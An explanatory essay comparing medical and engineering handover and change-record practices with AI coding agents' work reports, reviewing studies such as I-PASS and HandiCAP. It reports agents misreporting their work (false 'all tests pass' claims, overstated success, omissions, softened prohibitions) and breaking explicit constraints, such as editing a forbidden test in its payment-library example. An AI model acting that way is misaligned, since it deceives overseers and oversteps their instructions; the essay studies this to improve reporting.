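# Handover and change-reporting practices in medicine and engineering as precedents for AI agent reports

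## What are handovers and change records, and why compare an AI agent's report with them?

A handover is the transfer of unfinished work, and responsibility for it, from one person, team or AI agent to another. American sources call it a "handoff". For example, a nurse going off duty tells the night nurse that the patient in bed 6 still needs a blood test and is now in the night nurse's charge. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses the word for shift changes, exchanges between shift and day workers, and the transfer of a job from a plant's operators to the maintenance crew. It divides an effective handover into three parts: the outgoing staff prepare, the two sides exchange the information that matters for the task, and the incoming staff cross-check that information as they take responsibility.

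The Joint Commission (2017), which accredits American hospitals, defines a clinical handoff as "a transfer and acceptance of patient care responsibility". AHRQ's *Tool*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, requires the outgoing clinician to know that the incoming one is aware of taking over. A message that nobody reads therefore doesn't transfer responsibility, however complete it is.

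### Records of work and of departures from the plan

People on duty often keep a shift log, a running, time-stamped record of events, with entries such as "02:40, pump B stopped, seal leaking, fitter called." Other records track departures from a baseline, which is the approved plan, design or instruction, such as a signed drawing that calls for a 40 mm pipe. A deviation is any departure from what was asked or planned, whether the worker changed, skipped, added or assumed something. A fitter who installs a 50 mm pipe because the store has no 40 mm pipe has deviated from the drawing, even if his decision was good. His change record states what he altered, why, and who approved it, for example "Line 4, 50 mm pipe for 40 mm, none in stock, approved by shift engineer."

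Software teams keep similar records. Many store their code in Git, a system that saves successive states of a project. Git's glossary defines a commit as a single point in that history, and the programmer attaches a message to it, such as "Raise payment timeout to 30 seconds". Because Git stores states, a program can compare any two and print the lines that differ, which are called the diff. For the timeout change, the diff would contain one removed line with the old timeout and one added line with the new one. A pull request is a proposal to merge code changes into a project, with a written description for reviewers. For example, a developer might open one titled "Upgrade payment library" and ask a colleague to approve it. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes a layout that puts the description, the commits, the results of automated checks and the diff in one place, so the reviewer can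 see the author's account alongside a list of changes that a program generated.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools, with limited supervision. A coding agent might read a project's files, edit them and run the tests while the developer does something else. When it finishes, it writes a message about what it did. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers who delegate work to agents come back to that message instead of following each step. An agent that resumes a long task in a fresh session also depends on notes from the earlier one.

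Such a message is a handover, since it returns the work and the decision about it to the user. It is also the nearest thing to a change record of whatever the agent did differently from the instruction. Hospitals, plants and software teams have decades of experience with both, so we can look to them to learn what makes a report of a deviation reliable.

### An example: the payment library

A developer asks an agent to upgrade the library that handles card payments in an online shop, and tells it not to change the tests. (A test is a small program that runs part of the code and compares the result with the expected one.) The agent installs the new version, one test fails, and the agent edits that test until it passes. It skips a slow check that sends trial payments through the whole system. The upgrade also requires a new setting, the number of seconds to wait for the bank's reply, and the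 agent enters 30 without finding that figure anywhere. It then writes its report to the developer.

The developer has to decide whether to release the new version to customers. She needs to know that the upgrade is in place, which test the agent edited, and what that test required before and after the edit. She also needs to know that the slow check has not run, so nobody has seen a trial payment go through the new library, and that 30 seconds is a guess, along with the name of the file that contains it. Finally, she needs to know which of these matters she must settle before the release. The edited test is the clearest case because she had forbidden the edit, so the job is unfinished until she accepts the edit or has it undone.

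The same problems occur in real sessions. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 logs of developers working with coding agents for episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done. They kept 16,118 episodes. In 38.33% of them the agent had broken an explicit constraint, and in 22.58% it had misreported its own work. In 27.56% of the misreporting episodes the agent had also broken a constraint, typically reporting a condition as satisfied when the visible evidence contradicted it. These figures are shares of complaints, not rates per task, and they leave out the deviations a report most needs to disclose, such as a skipped check that no developer noticed.

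### Three ways a report can fail

The agent in the example could fail its user by leaving out a relevant fact, such as by writing "Upgraded the payment library and updated its configuration" without mentioning the slow check.

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much information agents' reports omit. They drew facts about failed attempts, risks, progress and decisions from the full records of agents' work on 37 coding tasks, and turned these facts into 4,799 questions. A language model scored 92.7% on the questions when given the full record, but 52.0% when given only the user's instructions and the agent's accumulated reports. The agents themselves scored 93.6% when questioned directly at the same points in the work, so the missing facts were available to them. In one task on Django, a web framework, an agent identified a risk that certain sites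 would return a server error, instead of a normal logout, to a user who changed a password and then came back on another device. A reader of its progress reports could not have learned what condition triggers the error.

A report can also mention something in too little detail. Two human annotators examined 195 of the facts that readers failed to recover. By their weighted estimates, 55.4% and 59.2% of the loss came from matters that the agent had mentioned without enough detail to answer a question about them, against 42.1% and 33.7% from matters it had not mentioned. In one report the agent referred to a test with a fake database program but left out that it had written two scripts with different purposes. Xu and colleagues then added a bare mention of the missing event to reports of this kind, and recovery did not improve. Adding evidence from the record raised recovery by 18.9 points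 over the bare mention, but the researchers chose that evidence using the reference answers, so the figure overstates what an unaided writer could do.

This result needs some caution because the readers in the study were models and a user does not need every fact that a question can cover. In a sample that Xu and colleagues checked, though, the gap was still 36.1 points among questions that two models both judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions. Reports also have to leave some actions out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with their action logs across 5,851 developer sessions and found that a message referred to about one action in eleven. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical message made four claims. A report of every action would be as long as the log, so the definition of omission depends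 mostly on what counts as "relevant".

A false claim is a statement that something was done or is true when it was not done or is not true. In the example, "All checks pass" would be a false claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a similar claim in a real session, where an agent reported "All tests pass" although the only commands in its log were text searches through the test files. Yang and colleagues checked a random sample of 435 work reports for unfaithful claims, which include both false claims and claims that go beyond what the records establish. One researcher compared each report with the records that preceded it, and a second verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%).

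Most of these agents had done real work. One merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code and wrote "Done", but it had pushed to a different place from the one the pull request was tracking, so the requested change had not reached the pull request. Another added code to create missing database tables and assured the user that the tables would now exist, but the code discarded every instruction it received because each began with a comment line. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. Yang and colleagues examined 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong after a user challenged them, and classed 69.3% as overstated success. This second collection probably overrepresents false claims that users could catch by trying the software.

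In the last kind of failure, which is harder to spot, a condition still appears in the report but no longer reads as binding. Suppose the agent writes, "One test needed a small adjustment, which you may like to look over." This discloses the edit and is arguably true, but it turns the developer's prohibition into an optional review.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on this loss. In its leading example, a reviewing agent finds that a summary for an outside vendor lacks the security approval required to send it. The handover note still mentions the approval, but as a formality to complete afterwards that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway. The paper describes a binding condition by four elements: the fact that work must stop, the requirement still open, the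 person who can resolve it, and what the receiver may do meanwhile. Agents given weakened notes chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of runs. Restoring only the stop label brought the rate to zero, while restoring only the open requirement left it at 73.4%.

That contrast supports treating the weakened condition as a failure in its own right, since knowing what was missing helped the receivers little until the note also told them to stop. But the contrast is partly a product of the set-up. The tasks were synthetic office requests with a short menu of actions, the researchers weakened the notes on purpose, and the receiving agents had a rule that a plain caveat was no reason to stop. A human reader might have stopped at the caveat. GitHub does not rely on the author's wording to show that a change is blocked. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, blockers and missing approvals appear in a merge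 status that is separate from the author's description.

### What the precedents share with an agent's report

In all these settings the sender has more information than the receiver, and the receiver has to act on what the sender reports. The night nurse decides whether to give a drug, and the developer decides whether to release the software. Receivers can ask questions, but they rarely ask about an event they have no reason to suspect.

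People handing over work are also short of time. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) describes outgoing workers who have to decide what matters and put it into words while coping with heavy workloads, interruptions and fading memory of detail. It cites research in which junior doctors relied more on memory for patient information that took longer to look up, and made more errors in preparing their handovers as a result. With an AI agent, the shortage of time falls mainly on the reader, because the agent can write a long report in seconds and the developer then has a few minutes to read it.

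Sometimes there is also an independent trace of what happened, such as a sensor reading, a diff, or a log of an agent's tool calls, which the surrounding software records as they occur. Bishop and colleagues treat such traces and the worker's own report as two partial accounts. Instruments are precise but record only what someone set them up to record, while a worker can pass on intentions and next steps but may forget or misremember. In a study of 13 simulated task states, the researchers estimated that combining the two preserved more useful information than either did alone, but they did not have anyone resume the work from the reports.

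In the payment example, the trace covers some deviations better than others. The edited test is in the diff, so a reviewer can find it even if the agent leaves it out of its report. The skipped check isn't in the diff, and a reader would have to think of looking for it to notice that its command is missing from the log. The guessed value appears in the diff as 30, exactly as it would if the agent had copied it from the library's manual. An agent's recorded reasoning might reveal the guess, but only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any, and the typical entry was 40 characters long. The user may therefore learn of an assumption only if the agent reports it.

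Their study gives another reason to worry about deviations in particular. They scored whether the sequence of actions implied by each final message was closer to the agent's stated plan or to its log. The further the agent had departed from its plan, the more the message tended to resemble the plan (a rank correlation of 0.55 over 2,327 sessions). The measure is coarse, with six types of action and few claims per message. It also uses the agent's own plan as the baseline, whereas the relevant baseline in the payment example is the developer's instruction. If the pattern also holds for instructions, agents' reports are least reliable when the agents have deviated most.

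Medicine and engineering have answers to parts of this problem, and each suggests a hypothesis about agents. A fixed order of topics may reduce omissions. A receiver who restates the message may expose a misunderstanding in time to correct it. Requiring a record of every departure from a baseline may reveal changes that a free-form summary would omit, and checking reports against an independent trace may reduce false claims. The comparison with human work doesn't establish these hypotheses, so later sections examine the evidence from the original fields and, where studies exist, from agents.

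Some of these practices may transfer poorly to AI agents. Those that work by jogging a tired nurse's memory may do little for an agent, since the agents that Xu and colleagues questioned could supply nearly all of what their reports lacked. People who report their own departures from procedure may fear blame, but Tang and colleagues suggest that agents face a different pressure, because training may reward working code and messages of completion more readily than honest self-reporting. They offer this as one possible explanation and did not test it. A developer can also often question the agent after reading its report, whereas a nurse goes home after handing over. However, the developer will only ask if something in the report prompts her to.

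## How much information is lost at a handover?

Bhabra and colleagues measured information loss in *An experimental comparison of handover methods* (2007). Doctors passed the details of 12 simulated patients through five successive handovers. At the end, 2.5% of the original information remained when the doctors only spoke, 85.5% when they also took notes, and 99% when they had a printed sheet of the patients' details.

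The 2.5% is what remained after five handovers, so it overstates the loss from a single one. If every handover lost the same proportion, speech alone would have kept about 48% each time (0.48⁵ ≈ 0.025), and note-taking about 97%. Small losses add up in a chain because a doctor at the fourth handover can't restore a fact that was lost at the second, and has no reason to ask about it.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much information a spoken handover loses in practice. A doctor on a ward who forgets a blood result can look it up, or see from the patient that something is wrong, but a simulated patient offers no such help. The experiment also largely removes the interruptions and tiredness of a busy ward, which would increase the loss.

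The 99% figure shows that facts already written on a sheet pass from one doctor to the next almost intact. It doesn't measure whether the doctors understood those facts or would have acted on them, or whether the writer of a real sheet includes the right ones. If the agent in the payment example left the skipped check out of its report, the report could pass through five readers without losing a word, and none of them would learn that the check was skipped.

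### What the sender thinks the receiver has understood

Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010, *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*) studied real handovers at the University of Chicago between paediatric interns, who are doctors in their first year of specialist training. They asked each outgoing intern to predict what information the incoming intern would name as most important for each patient, and why. They then asked the incoming interns what information was most important, and why. Both groups could consult the written handover notes during the interviews. The researchers held 52 interviews, 59% of those possible, covering 72 patients.

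When one intern handed over to another, the most important item about a patient failed to get across 60% of the time, although the outgoing intern believed it had. The two interns also disagreed about the reasons for 60% of the items. The missing reasons included why a patient was taking a particular drug (UChicago Medicine, *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital*, 2010). Even so, interns on both sides rated the handovers highly.

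Those handovers took place under good conditions. According to UChicago Medicine, the interns had a designated room and 10 to 15 minutes to talk, with more experienced doctors supervising. Arora had found in earlier research that many hospitals organise handovers much less carefully, if they hold them at all.

The 60% measures disagreement about priorities as well as lost facts. Chang and colleagues compared what two people named as important, so a case where the incoming intern heard the item but thought something else mattered more would count as a failure. Such disagreement is still serious, since the incoming intern has to decide which patient to check first, but the 60% can't be compared directly with Bhabra's percentages, which measure something different. Chang's study also covered trainees in one hospital and did not test whether patients came to harm.

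Tasks, such as "repeat the blood test at two", got across 65% of the time, and advice about what might happen and how to respond got across 69% of the time. Items of knowledge, such as "her kidneys are still recovering", got across 38% of the time. Incoming interns may have remembered tasks better because they would have to carry them out.

This matters for reports of deviations, because a deviation that has already happened reads as an item of knowledge. A reader may be less likely to take in "I edited the refund test" than "Before release, decide whether to keep my edit to the refund test." Chang and colleagues did not test such rewording, so this is only a reasonable guess.

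### Why the sender can't judge this alone

Chang and colleagues draw on the psychology of conversation to explain the overconfidence. Speakers interpret their own words using everything they know and tend to overestimate how much the listener has understood. An intern who says "keep an eye on bed 4" may mean it as a warning because she is thinking of a seizure at midnight and a drug that failed to stop it. The incoming intern hears a routine instruction that could apply to any patient. Boaz Keysar, a psychologist and co-author, said it is "very difficult for us to gauge how well we are understood".

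Having the receiver state what she now believes and plans to do, and comparing that with what the sender meant, is a better test of a handover than rereading the message or asking her whether it was clear. In read-back, the receiver does this during the handover by restating the message so that the sender can correct it. Rereading doesn't reveal the missing context because the sender still has it in mind. Asking the receiver doesn't reveal it either, because a receiver who never heard about the seizure doesn't know that anything is missing. This may be why the interns gave high ratings to handovers that had failed.

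An agent checking its own report may be in a similar position. The agents that Xu and colleagues questioned could use their own records to answer questions that a reader of their reports could not. An agent may therefore find its report clear because it knows things the developer doesn't. Chang and colleagues studied only people, so their result makes this plausible but doesn't establish it.

### What malpractice claims add

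Neither study followed patients to see whether lost information hurt them. Malpractice claims start with an alleged injury, so reviewers can look back for communication failures that preceded it. In *Frequency and Nature of Communication and Handoff Failures in Medical Malpractice Claims*, Humphrey, Sundberg and colleagues (2022) reviewed a random sample of 498 American claims from 2001 to 2011. They found a communication failure in 49% of the claims, and 40% of those failures involved a handover, or about one claim in five overall.

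The details that most often went wrong were the diagnosis, how ill the patient was, and the contingency plan (what to do if the patient gets worse). In Kusterbeck's *Many ED Malpractice Claims Are Rooted in Poor Communication*, Christopher Landrigan, a co-author of the study, describes a kind of case he has seen on the ward. A patient with a shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain, goes to a general ward because a neurologist thinks the shunt is probably working. If the patient deteriorates, the ward staff have to call neurosurgeons very quickly, and they need to know that beforehand. Sundberg, quoted in *Improving Patient Handoffs Helps Reduce Malpractice Claims* (2022), said that most of the communication failures involved some omission.

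These figures come from claims, which are a heavily selected sample of what happens in hospitals. A case enters the database only if a patient or relative believes that care caused harm and pursues it. Humphrey notes that claims are a small subset of the cases in which a handover contributed to harm. They may also over-represent bad communication, because people who feel that nobody listened to them or explained what happened may be more inclined to sue. CRICO, whose database Humphrey and colleagues sampled, reported an unsympathetic response to a patient's complaint in 11% of 7,149 communication cases. In Humphrey's sample, 53% of the communication failures were between a provider and a patient rather than between clinicians.

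A second difficulty is that the sample has no comparison group. It contains no handovers that went well, and none that lost information without harming anyone. According to The Joint Commission, a typical teaching hospital may have more than 4,000 handovers a day. Estimating how dangerous a poor handover is would require knowing how many of these lose important information without causing harm.

The 49% also depends on what reviewers count as a communication failure. Two researchers both read 50 of the claims and agreed on 81% of them, with a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The Joint Commission cites another estimate, released in 2016, that communication failures contributed to 30% of malpractice claims. The two studies may have drawn on different cases, but the 19-point gap suggests that neither percentage is precise. Humphrey and colleagues'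 judgement that a handover tool could have averted 77% of the handover failures also calls for caution, because they knew how each case had ended and Landrigan co-founded the institute that developed I-PASS, one such tool.

### The claim that 80% of serious errors come from miscommunication

Talks and articles about patient safety often cite a much larger figure, an estimate that 80% of serious medical errors involve miscommunication between caregivers at a handover. It was in circulation by October 2010, when the Joint Commission Center for Transforming Healthcare (2010), an affiliate of the American accrediting body, opened a press release with it but gave no source. The release also reports a measured result, that receivers couldn't safely care for the patient after more than 37% of handovers at the participating hospitals, but the share of errors that involve handovers can't be inferred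 from that.

A few months later Klaus Nether, the Center's project leader, repeated the 80% in *Tackling hand-off communications* (2011). He said that the Joint Commission's database of sentinel events (unexpected deaths or serious injuries) validated the figure because it listed communication breakdowns among the leading causes. That doesn't follow, because a leading cause can account for far less than 80% of cases, particularly when one event can have several causes, and communication covers much more than handovers.

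By 2014 the Center was using more modest language. The Joint Commission's summary of its project (2014) calls miscommunication a major contributing factor and quotes an Australian estimate that communication problems caused 11% of the preventable events that left patients permanently disabled. Landrigan still gave a range of 50% to 80% for the most serious hospital errors when discussing the malpractice study in 2022.

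In *Debunking the myth that the majority of medical errors are attributed to communication*, Clapper and Ching (2020) checked the sources of such claims. A Joint Commission presentation seemed to attribute nearly 70% of medical errors to staff communication, but when they wrote to the presenter, she explained that she had meant 70% of the errors already due to communication. A policy brief stated that research had traced 70% of all medical errors to breakdowns in team interactions. Its citation led to a book review that gave a different number for a different measure. The review said that, according to the book, more than 80% of errors came from non-communication or miscommunication.

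Clapper and Ching then searched research from 1998 to 2018 and found 42 studies that reported the causes of medical errors. Wrong actions dominated in 20 studies, failures to take a needed action in six, and miscommunication in four. In the remaining 12, all three contributed, but miscommunication was prevalent in only three. They found no reliable data to support the claim that most errors come from miscommunication.

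Their review is good evidence that the claim lacks support, but it doesn't supply a replacement. It counts studies rather than errors, so four out of 42 doesn't mean that communication causes 9.5% of errors. Its categories are also awkward for studying handovers. One study it covers described handovers with inaccurate or incomplete information, and Clapper and Ching attribute these flaws to faulty judgement, poor memory and neglect of standard tools "rather than miscommunication". A nurse who forgets to mention an overdue blood test has given an incomplete report, but by that reasoning her lapse might not count as a communication error.

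*Impacts of Communication Type and Quality on Patient Safety Incidents* (Keshtkar, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough estimate of the harm from poor communication, based on 46 studies from 2013 onwards. In the 42 studies that examined it alongside other causes, poor communication contributed to a median of 24% of incidents, and the middle half of those studies ranged from 12% to 46.8%. In the four that examined whether it was the only identified cause, the median was 13.2%.

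Keshtkar and colleagues rate the strength of this evidence as low or very low. Thirty-two of the studies relied on staff reporting errors voluntarily, and none compared better communication with worse. The 24% also covers all communication, including with patients, so the share involving handovers must be smaller unless the studies missed many handover failures. These studies don't support a figure near 80%, but communication would still be a substantial problem if it contributed to roughly a quarter of incidents.

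### When the anaesthetist changes during an operation

An anaesthetist whose shift ends during an operation may hand the patient over to a colleague and leave. Hospitals record these handovers, so researchers can compare these patients' outcomes with those of a large group of similar patients who had no handover. Claims and incident reports lack such a comparison group.

*Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality Among Adults* used this approach for 102,156 people who had heart surgery in Ontario between 2008 and 2019. Patients whose anaesthetist changed were more likely to die within 30 days and within a year. Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes*, combined that study with 13 others, covering more than a million patients. They report that a handover was associated with a 44% higher risk of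 death or serious complications in hospital (95% confidence interval 23% to 69%).

The 44% is inconsistent with the individual results the review lists for the eight studies behind it. In six of them, the ratio of the odds of a bad outcome with and without a handover lies between 0.89 and 1.12, where 1 means no difference. Only one of the other two has a single combined ratio in the list, and it is 1.44. No weighted average of these seven ratios could reach the pooled 1.44, and an equal weighting comes to about 1.1. The review's discussion doesn't mention the discrepancy. Until someone explains it, the individual studies are a better guide than the pooled figure, and most of them suggest a small increase in risk or none.

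Even a small increase might not come from the handover. Thirteen of the 14 studies used past hospital records, so the handovers weren't assigned at random. Operations that run into trouble tend to last longer and are more likely to outlast a shift, so a change of anaesthetist can be a sign that the patient was already doing badly. Most of the studies adjusted for the length of the operation and how ill the patient was beforehand, but they couldn't adjust for differences that the records don't capture.

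The studies also defined handover differently, and the share of patients who had one ranged from under 2% to over 40%. Zou and colleagues point out that most of the studies recorded that the staff had changed but little or nothing about what the outgoing anaesthetist said. A link between handovers and deaths in such data can't show that lost information caused the deaths.

Patients who get a handover may differ from those who don't, and a randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning handovers by chance. *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality, Readmission, or Postoperative Complications Among Adults* (Meersch et al., 2022) reports the HandiCAP trial, which enrolled 1,817 seriously ill adults at 12 German centres who were due to have major surgery lasting at least two hours. The trial randomly assigned each patient either to a complete handover to another anaesthetist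 or to the same anaesthetist until the end. Within 30 days, 30% of patients in the handover group and 33% in the other group had died, returned to hospital or had a serious complication. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance, as were the differences in all 19 secondary outcomes.

The trial's confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.72 to 1.10, which is strong evidence against a 44% increase in risk. It doesn't rule out a small harm, because the interval includes the odds ratios of 1.08 and 1.09 that two of the large record studies found. The results are consistent with a handover adding up to 1.9 percentage points to the rate of bad outcomes. There were also too few deaths to draw firm conclusions about mortality, 19 with a handover and 30 without.

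The trial left out night and weekend surgery, when tiredness and stress may make handovers worse, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials, a site that summarised a talk by the investigator Melanie Meersch-Dini. None of the centres used a standard handover protocol, but Meersch-Dini said the team told anaesthetists what to pass on and let them decide how, which may have made these handovers more complete than usual. In Germany a senior anaesthetist also supervises three or four operating rooms at once, so in some cases a second person may have known the patient. The supervisors knew which patients were in the trial, while the anaesthetists in the room did not, according to a conference report by ESAIC, the European anaesthesiology society.

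HandiCAP doesn't contradict the Chicago study, because the trial measured patients' outcomes, not what the incoming anaesthetist knew. A handover can lose information and still do no net harm if a rested doctor replaces a tired one. Some losses are also easy to repair in the operating room. An anaesthetist who arrives halfway through can read the patient's blood pressure from the monitor and the drugs already given from the chart, even if the outgoing colleague mentions neither. But she can't learn from either that her colleague was unsure about a dose and meant to come back to it.

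## Do structured clinical handovers reduce harm to patients?

Many hospitals try to prevent these losses by having staff cover the same topics in the same order at every handover. A tired sender then doesn't have to decide what to mention, and the receiver can more easily notice a missing topic. AHRQ expects organisations with a standard approach to be more likely to avoid harmful omissions.

*Making Healthcare Safer IV*, AHRQ's continuing review of safety practices, looked for studies that measured how 12 handover tools affect patient outcomes, such as medical errors or deaths. It found more than one study only for I-PASS and SBAR. It concluded that I-PASS "probably" improves patient outcomes and that SBAR "may" do so. Most of the evidence comes from before-and-after studies, which have no randomly assigned comparison group. The team that created I-PASS also conducted the largest studies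 of it.

### What I-PASS and SBAR ask for

I-PASS is named after its five parts. In this invented example, a doctor going off duty hands over the care of a boy called Leo to the night doctor.

| Part of I-PASS | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How ill the patient is | "Leo in bed 4 could get worse tonight." |
| Patient summary | Why the patient is in hospital, what has happened since, and the current plan | "He's seven and came in this morning with a severe asthma attack. He needed his inhaled drug every hour until four, and now has it every two hours." |
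| Action list | Tasks for the receiver | "Examine him at ten, and repeat his potassium test at midnight, because the drug can lower it." |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might happen, and what to do if it does | "He may tire overnight. If he needs the drug every hour again, call intensive care straight away." |
| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver restates the handover | "Leo may get worse, so I'll examine him at ten and repeat the potassium in the morning. If he's back to hourly treatment, I'll call intensive care." |

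The action list covers tasks the night doctor has to do whatever happens, and the contingency plans cover tasks that arise only if Leo gets worse.

The synthesis is a read-back, the only part that the receiver supplies. Here the night doctor has the wrong time for the potassium test, and the outgoing doctor can correct her before he leaves. But her read-back wouldn't reveal a fact he had forgotten to mention, such as a penicillin allergy.

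SBAR has four parts: situation, background, assessment and recommendation. Staff use it to call for help as well as to change shifts. If Leo got worse at two in the morning, his nurse might phone the doctor and say that he can't finish a sentence (situation), that he came in with asthma and has been having his drug every two hours (background), that he seems to be tiring (assessment), and that the doctor should come now (recommendation). The unfinished work goes in the recommendation. Basic SBAR doesn't include a check by the receiver, but *Standardisation Strategies for Nursing Handovers in Paediatric Hospitalisation* (Buck Sainz-Rozas, García Fernández and Duque Domínguez, 2026) lists variants, such as SBAR-R and ISBARR, that add a read-back.

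Neither I-PASS nor SBAR has a part for deviations from the plan. Suppose the outgoing doctor skipped a chest X-ray that the consultant had ordered, because Leo was too breathless to leave the ward. He might mention it in the patient summary, or put it on the action list if Leo still needs it, but neither format prompts him to say that he departed from the plan. The evidence below is therefore about whether structure gets clinical information across and reduces harm, and we can learn little directly from it about whether structure gets people to disclose deviations.

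### The nine-hospital study

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested I-PASS on children's wards at nine teaching hospitals in the United States and Canada. Residents, who are doctors in specialist training, gave the handovers.

The hospitals introduced the five headings as part of a larger programme. Residents attended a two-hour workshop, spent an hour practising handovers in role play, and worked through a computer module. Senior doctors also had training, and they watched residents' handovers and gave feedback using observation forms. Each hospital built the headings into its written handover document and ran a campaign, with a logo and posters, to keep the practice going.

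Each hospital collected data for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and collected data for another six months at the same time of year as the first period. Matching the seasons matters because the illnesses on a children's ward change through the year. The hospitals started in three waves between 2011 and 2013, so a single outside event is unlikely to explain a change at all of them.

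A research nurse at each hospital looked for errors by reviewing all the medical records and orders on the ward, covering every day of the week. The nurse also read formal incident reports, asked the ward's nurses about errors, and collected reports that residents filled in after their shifts. Two doctors then classified each suspected incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the programme. They counted a preventable failure in the process of care as a medical error, and harm caused by such an error as a preventable adverse event.

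Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable adverse events fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. That is about one fewer error for every 18 admissions and one fewer preventable injury for every 70.

Handovers took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient after the programme and 2.4 before it. Observers who followed residents for more than 8,000 hours found no significant change in the time residents spent with patients or at a computer. These measurements cover the periods before and after the programme, so they leave out the time staff spent on training in between.

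Two results support the view that better handovers caused at least part of the improvement. First, each of the nine items that the researchers checked in written handovers appeared more often, as did each of the five they checked in conversations. Second, the rate of adverse events that the doctors judged unpreventable hardly changed, from 3.0 to 2.8 per 100 admissions. If the nurses had become less thorough at finding incidents, that rate should have fallen too. The second result is imperfect evidence because the two doctors agreed on whether an event was preventable only 72% of the time (kappa 0.44).

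When scoring handovers, the researchers counted the action list as present if it contained tasks or a statement that there was nothing to do, and they treated contingency plans the same way. An explicit "none" is useful in other reports too, because a reader who finds a section blank can't tell whether there was nothing to say or the writer forgot.

Under the programme, errors in diagnosis fell from 3.3 to 2.1 per 100 admissions, but medication errors, which made up about half of the total at the start, barely changed (12.0 to 11.1). This is plausible because a night doctor can learn from a better handover why her colleague suspects a particular illness, but it won't stop her from miscalculating a dose. It's harder to explain why errors in taking histories and examining patients fell from 43 to none. Better handovers should reduce those only modestly, so something else may have changed too,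 perhaps how the reviewers sorted incidents into categories.

Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals and rose slightly at two of the other three. The two hospitals with the highest starting rates had some of the largest drops, from 54.0 to 29.8 and from 56.3 to 39.8 per 100 admissions. Without those two, the overall rate falls by 13% instead of 23%, from about 17.3 to 15.1. Unusually high rates often fall by themselves because they were partly due to chance. But those hospitals may simply have had more room to improve, and leaving them out after seeing the results is only a rough check.

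Starmer and colleagues acknowledged that their design couldn't show that the programme caused the improvement. The nurses who searched for errors knew which period they were in, and the study had no comparison hospitals without the programme. They also couldn't explain why errors didn't fall at three hospitals where handovers had improved.

### What residents reported at 32 hospitals

The I-PASS team then tried the programme in a wider range of hospitals, including 12 community hospitals and many wards for adults. *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022), an article in ACP Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, describes the results. Between 2015 and 2017, 2,735 residents at 32 hospitals took part. Major adverse events that residents attributed to handovers fell 47%, from 1.7 to 0.9 per resident per year. Minor ones fell by almost the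 same proportion, from 17.5 to 9.3.

These figures come from a survey that residents filled in at the end of each rotation, which is a weaker measure than the nurses' daily search in the earlier study. A resident can report only the errors she noticed, and she has to judge whether a handover caused the event. The response rate was 58.6%, and the residents knew whether their hospital had introduced I-PASS. A newly trained resident might report fewer problems because she believes the programme works, or more because she has learned to look for them, and we can't tell from the survey which effect was stronger.

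The 47% reduction is not evidence that I-PASS worked better here than in the nine hospitals, where preventable adverse events fell by 30%, because the surveys counted only events that residents blamed on handovers, while the earlier study counted preventable harm from any cause. The headline of *I-PASS this patient to you*, from Boston Children's Hospital, says that improved handovers cut adverse events by almost half, but it doesn't mention that residents reported the events or that only handover-related ones counted.

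The evidence that the handovers themselves improved is stronger, although the people rating them also knew whether the programme had started. The share of spoken handovers that included all five key elements rose from 20% to 66%, and the share of written ones from 10% to 74%. The share of handovers with a good synthesis by the receiver rose from 31% to 83%, so doctors can learn to do a read-back routinely. The team gave these hospitals outside coaching, but less money and administrative help than the original nine. The hospitals were still using I-PASS a year after the study ended.

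Landrigan and Starmer co-founded the I-PASS institute, a company that sells training and software, and both hold shares in it. Boston Children's Hospital also discloses that it holds shares. These financial interests are a reason to want confirmation from other teams, though they don't make the results wrong.

### What other teams found

Confirmation that structured handovers reduce harm to patients is weak so far. AHRQ found two randomised trials of I-PASS, both in intensive care. Units adopted I-PASS one after another in a random order, and those still waiting served as a comparison. Neither trial found a significant effect on patients' outcomes.

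The reviewers point out that outcomes such as length of stay and preventable deaths are less sensitive than a count of errors. A handover that prevents a delayed blood test may have no visible effect on how long a patient stays. This explanation fits one of the two trials less well, because that trial, in Argentine children's intensive care units, tracked adverse events, which is close to what the original team had measured. Handovers in that trial also became longer, at 7.3 minutes compared with 6.0.

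Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, also found better handovers without a significant change in rates of readmission, infection or blood clots. They examined 705 electronic handovers, and eight of nine quality measures were still better 18 months after the programme began than at the start.

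Results are also mixed beyond I-PASS. *Physician inpatient handoffs* (Allen-Dicker, Kerwin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 studies, six of them randomised, of attempts to improve handovers between hospital doctors. Adverse events fell significantly in three of the 16 studies that measured them, and medical errors in three of seven. None of the four studies that measured deaths found a significant reduction. These counts can hide a real benefit, because many of the studies were too small to detect one.

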